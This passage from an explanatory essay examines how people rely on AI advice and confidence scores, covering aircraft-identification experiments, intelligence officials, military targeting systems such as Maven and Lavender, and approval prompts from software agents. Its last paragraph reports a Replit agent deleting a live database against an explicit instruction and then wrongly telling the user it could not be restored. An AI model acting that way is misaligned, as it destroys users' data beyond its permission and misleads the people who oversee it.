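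The finding that numbers encourage caution is harder to apply to AI confidence estimates. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser compared percentages with phrases, but a designer of AI software may be choosing between a percentage and no estimate. The researchers also stressed in their scenarios that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information, and gave probabilities for what could go wrong, including harm to soldiers and civilians. A screen that shows nothing but a 92% chance that a target is an enemy leaves out this information.

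Officials may also react differently to a percentage from a machine than to one from an analyst. They might consider it more objective, or they might distrust it because they cannot question the machine about its reasoning. All these officials were rating hypothetical proposals, so the results show what they would support more reliably than what they would order.

### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

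Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest test of AI advice in a military task. The 9,000 participants had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They first practiced on five aircraft and learned whether they had been right. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden. After most answers, they received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

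In the experiment, a "high-confidence" adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, while a "low-confidence" one was still in testing and training. Participants therefore knew something about the adviser's background, but they had no confidence score showing how likely each piece of advice was to be right. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct, so the extensively tested advisers were no more accurate than the others.

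Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. If half of the advice was right, advisers would have disagreed with participants about half the time. If participants changed their answer only after a disagreement, they would have done so in about 46% of disagreements. This is lower than the 58–67% of identifications that people reversed in Holbrook's drone experiments when the robot disagreed. However, Holbrook's participants were relying on memory, while Horowitz and Kahn's had just learned from practice how good they were at the task.

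Describing the AI as extensively tested made people only about 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answer. Making the aircraft harder to identify had about twice that effect. People who had identified all five practice aircraft correctly changed their answer about 20% of the time when the AI was described as extensively tested and 16% when it was not. People who had got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answer more than 25% of the time with either description. The people who most needed to know whether the AI was reliable therefore seem to have paid the least attention to how it had been tested.

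People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after receiving its advice. The rate was 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overestimate what AI can do. A short AI course could therefore make soldiers more willing to follow AI advice, unless it also covers the errors AI makes.

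Participants identified the aircraft but never had to decide whether to fire, so the experiment measured beliefs rather than decision thresholds. More recent research has studied people closer to military decisions. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested automation bias and algorithm aversion among cadets at the United States Military Academy, who are training to become officers but do not yet handle real intelligence as analysts and commanders do.

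### How officials and analysts use AI-assisted intelligence

Senior British officials were much warier of AI than many members of the public in these experiments. Between June 2023 and January 2024, Hughes and colleagues interviewed 30 people, including intelligence analysts and government officials, individually or in groups. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to an imaginary threat to an election. The officials received intelligence reports supposedly based on a machine-learning system.

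Officials questioned intelligence from AI much more closely than they usually question other sources. All were uncomfortable with models whose reasoning nobody could explain, and they asked for other evidence to support the results. They were more willing to believe that AI could detect an event than that it could identify the cause. They considered the AI's findings a good reason to investigate further, but not enough on their own to justify high-stakes action.

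Using AI as a reason to investigate is sensible when a decision is irreversible, because officials can still wait. But investigating is a safeguard only if the additional evidence is independent of what the AI used. If a second report relies on the same intercepted messages as the AI, officials could count one piece of evidence twice, as the Danish physicians did with overlapping test results.

The exercise had no comparison group that received the same intelligence from human analysts, so it can't show whether the officials believed the AI less than they would a human source or required more certainty before acting on it. Hughes and colleagues warn that the officials may have behaved differently because researchers were watching. Hughes and colleagues also expect officials to demand less reassurance as AI becomes more familiar.

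Senior officials may not see an AI's confidence estimate. Most of the people Hughes and colleagues consulted thought a final report would usually need to say only that analysts had used AI. The researchers propose that analysts reduce a model's technical measurements to two ratings, one for accuracy and one for consistency over time, and combine these into a single rating of statistical confidence. That rating would influence the wording of the final report. Officials could request more detail, and experts could brief them before especially important decisions.

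Having an analyst convert the AI's score into a single verbal rating would spare busy officials from interpreting error rates, but they would depend on her reading of the AI's uncertainty. If she misjudges a 92% score, the official sees only her phrase, such as "very likely", and cannot detect the mistake. The rating also leaves out how much further investigation might change the estimate, unless she adds this.

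*Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) describes a 2025 study by Dhami, Witt and De Werd that compared verbal and visual ways of presenting uncertainty in intelligence analysis. Analysts responded slightly more to differences in verbal probabilities, but interpreted every format inconsistently.

Dreslin and Baweja, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, illustrate the danger with the case of the American warship *Vincennes*. In 1988 its crew received reports that an approaching aircraft was descending to attack, while the aircraft's transponder identified it as a commercial flight. The crew shot down the plane, an Iranian airliner, with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

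Dreslin and Baweja plan to interview analysts at four American national laboratories. They will show the analysts AI outputs that express uncertainty in different ways, and ask how they interpret each one and whether it would affect their trust. As of July 2025, they had not begun the interviews. They suggest a later controlled experiment to measure whether the way uncertainty is expressed changes how much people rely on the AI and how accurately they decide.

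## Records of use in military targeting and by software agents

Armed forces use AI to find targets for lethal strikes. Records of these strikes rarely show what an operator saw on her screen, what she believed, or what she would have done without the software. Most of these records come from journalists who rely on officials' statements, anonymous sources and survivors' accounts.

### From a detection to a strike order

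The best-documented system is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It is now the main product of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage that analysts had no time to watch, using AI. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how people use it. Computer-vision models examine live video and draw a yellow box around each potential target, and analysts check the labels. An operator selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other forces that could strike it. The operator compares these options by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike from the same screen, and watches the result.

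A vision model typically gives each detection a score, and the software draws a box only when the score is above a cutoff. Like the raw output of other classifiers, the score is not the probability that the label is right. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Maven, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the early boxes flickered because the models processed each video frame separately. With a cutoff of 0.50, for example, an object that scored 0.52 in one frame and 0.47 in the next would get a box and then lose it. Analysts found the flicker distracting and soon stopped using the software. But the flicker was also a rough sign that a detection was uncertain, which a steady box does not show.

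Public accounts don't make clear whether operators see the scores. CSIS mentions boxes, labels and ranked options but no percentage. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson describes the original idea as a white dot on a map that a user could click to get a target's coordinates. If operators see only a box or a dot, they depend on whoever chose the cutoff, as did the loan specialists who saw only "yes" or "no".

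A detection shows that a person or vehicle is present, but not whose side they are on. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the civilian harm monitoring group Airwars, uses a fictional attack to explain how software might make that judgment. The software uses a man's phone calls, social media and movements to score how likely he is to belong to the enemy army. The man, called Christo, scores 7 out of 10, which is the cutoff for treating someone as an enemy. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the score. Commanders quickly approve a surveillance drone, whose software then identifies people loading crates into trucks, and the analyst recommends a strike.

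Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which produced the story with Airwars. She said in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that such algorithms feed into one another, each with its own flaws. If a conclusion depends on five steps that are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five are right only 59% of the time. An officer who sees only the final recommendation may not realize how much doubt has built up.

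When Manson studied Maven in 2023 and 2024, its developers counted six points in the decision process that involved a human. Software was replacing people at three of them and leaving a person to supervise at one. A commander still made the final decision to strike. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Manson points out that this doesn't guarantee that a human will take part in every decision.

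### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation of a system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the army had used it to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that Lavender at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets. One of Abraham's sources said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". According to the sources, the main check was that the target was a man.

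The sources also said that the army had tested a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. But the rate might not hold, because the length of the list depended, according to one source, on the army's threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. Lowering the threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them, so a sample taken at a higher threshold would overstate the accuracy of the longer list.

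The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify independently that each target was legitimate. According to the Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*, the army also argues that its AI systems make strikes more precise. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because they have neither the ratings nor a record of how long officers spent on each name.

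If Abraham's sources are right, the army accepted an error rate of about 10% when it approved Lavender. An officer who confirmed a name in 20 seconds was therefore applying a decision threshold that her superiors had set, and did not have to be persuaded by the system's ratings. More accurate ratings would have changed who was on the list without making the officers check it more carefully.

### Speed and scale in the Iran war

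The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, 2026. According to CSIS, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that AI tools sifted data in seconds so that leaders could make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He added that humans would always make the final decision about what to shoot.

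A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each approval could have taken longer because planners can choose fixed targets long before a war and many teams can work at once. If 50 teams had shared the first day's targets equally, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Manson told Hendrix that the pace was not necessarily the result of AI. She said the public would need to know how long the military spent on each decision and how many sources it used to check each target to judge whether the vetting was adequate.

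Staffing figures give a better reason for concern. CSIS cites an assessment of military exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Maven, said that before such technology people spent about 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analyzing it. If that was true of the 2003 team, it did as much analysis as 60 people working on nothing else. A team of 20 could do at most a third as much analysis per target, even if the software collected all the data. This rough estimate suggests that saving time on data collection may not leave more time for judgment.

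A faster campaign can also kill more civilians even if the operators' beliefs and thresholds stay the same. If 1% of strikes hit the wrong target, 100 strikes produce one such mistake and 1,000 produce ten. A rise in deaths is therefore weak evidence of automation bias unless researchers know how many strikes there were and how the rules for approving them changed.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

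Early explanations focused on outdated intelligence. According to Klare, a preliminary American assessment found that intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. Officials told *The New York Times* in March that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. In June, Bloomberg reported that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site years earlier. Shafirko (2026) relays the story in a Russian-language report for the state outlet Vesti, writing that the analyst recorded the changes in a digital tool that was not connected to the official targeting database, so the information never reached commanders.

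Klare also writes that the site was on an AI-generated target list that people had not adequately supervised, but he calls AI's role in the strike unclear. In September, however, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who said that overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and staffing cuts had all contributed to the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings, but its headline makes AI sound like the only cause. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the site as a target.

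The Pentagon has not confirmed this publicly. In July, members of Congress demanded that it release the findings of its inquiry into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but it had still not published them in late October. The retired general David Petraeus said then that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision.

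These explanations are compatible, because an outdated record could have led either a human planner or a computer program to the school. AI would also be a cause if using it shortened a review that would otherwise have caught the mistake. To find out, investigators would need to know whether the site was on a target list before planners used Maven, what Maven displayed about it, and whether reviewers would normally have looked at a recent image. Lawfare published an argument that the real problem was a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not it involved AI.

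A better confidence estimate might not have prevented the strike. Software could give a well-calibrated 99% confidence that a building's coordinates matched a military site in the database, and the match could be right, even if the database was years out of date. The percentage would not show whether the site was still military. Displaying when someone had last verified the site would have been more useful, because it would have shown how much remained to be checked. Waiting for that check might also have done little harm because a building cannot move, although commanders who want to surprise an enemy on the first day of a war have some reason not to delay.

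Some critics worry more about armies' routine reliance on such systems than about this one strike. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that this reliance can make civilian harm seem normal. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control.

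### The vehicle near Barisha

A 2019 strike shows how AI can lead to an attack without displaying a confidence estimate. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 meters away, a farm worker called Barakat was riding home with two friends. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, reports that the AI system Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. Barakat lost an arm and both his friends died. He said they were civilians returning from an olive press. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

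By this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat is right, the fatal mistake was concluding that the people inside were a threat, and nothing in the account suggests that Maven assessed whether they were. Because of the detection, the commander faced a decision he would not otherwise have had to make, during a raid in which hesitation could have endangered his troops. Even if he required as much certainty as before, more detections meant more chances to be wrong.

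Better detection can also protect people. Manson told Hendrix that in Somalia, Maven once spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen, which could have saved soldiers' lives. Whether better detection saves lives overall depends partly on what commanders do with the extra detections.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The same investigation by Shabibi compares American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

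| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher average toll per strike, which might be a sign of worse decisions.

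But the rules for strikes also changed. Commanders had previously needed near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. The Intercept (2020) reported that President Trump removed this requirement for parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. According to Bot Mutiny, the administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Such an order lowers the threshold for striking, so one would expect more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike, with or without AI.

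The before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes. Its "before" period includes the nine months in which the looser rules already applied. A better test would compare those nine months with the nine months after Maven's arrival, since the looser rules applied in both. It would still be a weak test, because people may not have begun relying on Maven as soon as it arrived. Manson says that analysts in Somalia quickly stopped using the first algorithms and that the technology worked poorly for years. In her book, she reports that the earliest models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%, though not necessarily in Somalia.

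The number of strikes has also followed changes of president more closely than changes in technology. Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025) cites New America, a research institute, which counted 219 strikes in Trump's first term. Common Dreams reports 51 during President Biden's four years and a new annual record after Trump returned to office. The Pentagon kept expanding Maven under Biden, so strikes should not have fallen so far if the software had been the main cause of the earlier rise.

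The death counts are uncertain. New America estimated 6 to 31 civilian deaths for the whole of Trump's first term, while the new analysis has at least 79 in two years. In an earlier summary, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gave at least 91 deaths since 2007 in incidents with fairly strong evidence, and at least 244 when it included weaker allegations. The new analysis has at least 104 deaths in four of those years, so it probably includes some of the weaker allegations. The American military has accepted responsibility for five deaths. If local reporting of strikes improved after 2017, part of the apparent rise could be due to Airwars hearing about more deaths.

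Shabibi concludes more cautiously that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that but also provide little evidence that Maven increased harm. Researchers could learn more by comparing strikes that used AI with similar ones that did not, if the military recorded which were which. Airwars asked the military about a February 2024 strike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. An official had said that Maven helped identify the targets in that night's attacks. A military spokesperson first answered that there was no sign of AI in the targeting process, and then that there was "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the official had described.

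### When software agents ask permission

Software agents leave much better records of human approval. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks on a computer, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Many agents ask the user for approval before a risky step. The request usually shows the proposed action but gives no estimate of how likely it is to be right.

In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. The company warned that people who see many such requests stop paying attention to them, and it introduced software that makes some of these decisions for the user.

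The 93% approval rate does not show whether users approve too many requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 70 would cause harm. A perfectly careful user refuses those 70 and approves the other 930. An inattentive user who refuses 7% of requests at random also approves 930, including about 65 of the 70 harmful ones. If nearly all the requests are harmless, an even higher approval rate could be sensible.

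The average approval rate is also a poor measure of how users treat irreversible steps, because so few steps are irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer interface appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If permission requests included the same share of irreversible actions, users could refuse half of them and lower the overall approval rate by only 0.4 percentage points. A developer would have to publish a separate rate for irreversible steps to show whether people are more careful with them.

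Even a separate rate would not show whether users refused the right requests. Developers could find out by adding a few harmful requests that the software would never carry out, much as the researchers in Pakistan planted errors in medical advice. The shares of harmful and harmless requests that users refused would reveal both their sensitivity and their criterion. Adding a confidence estimate to only some requests would test whether it makes people approve too readily.

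Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. With experience, users seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This is reasonable when the agent edits files whose earlier versions are saved, but interrupting it can't undo an email it has already sent.

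Agents can also misjudge whether a step is reversible. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from the software company Replit had deleted his company's live database, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent then told him he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.
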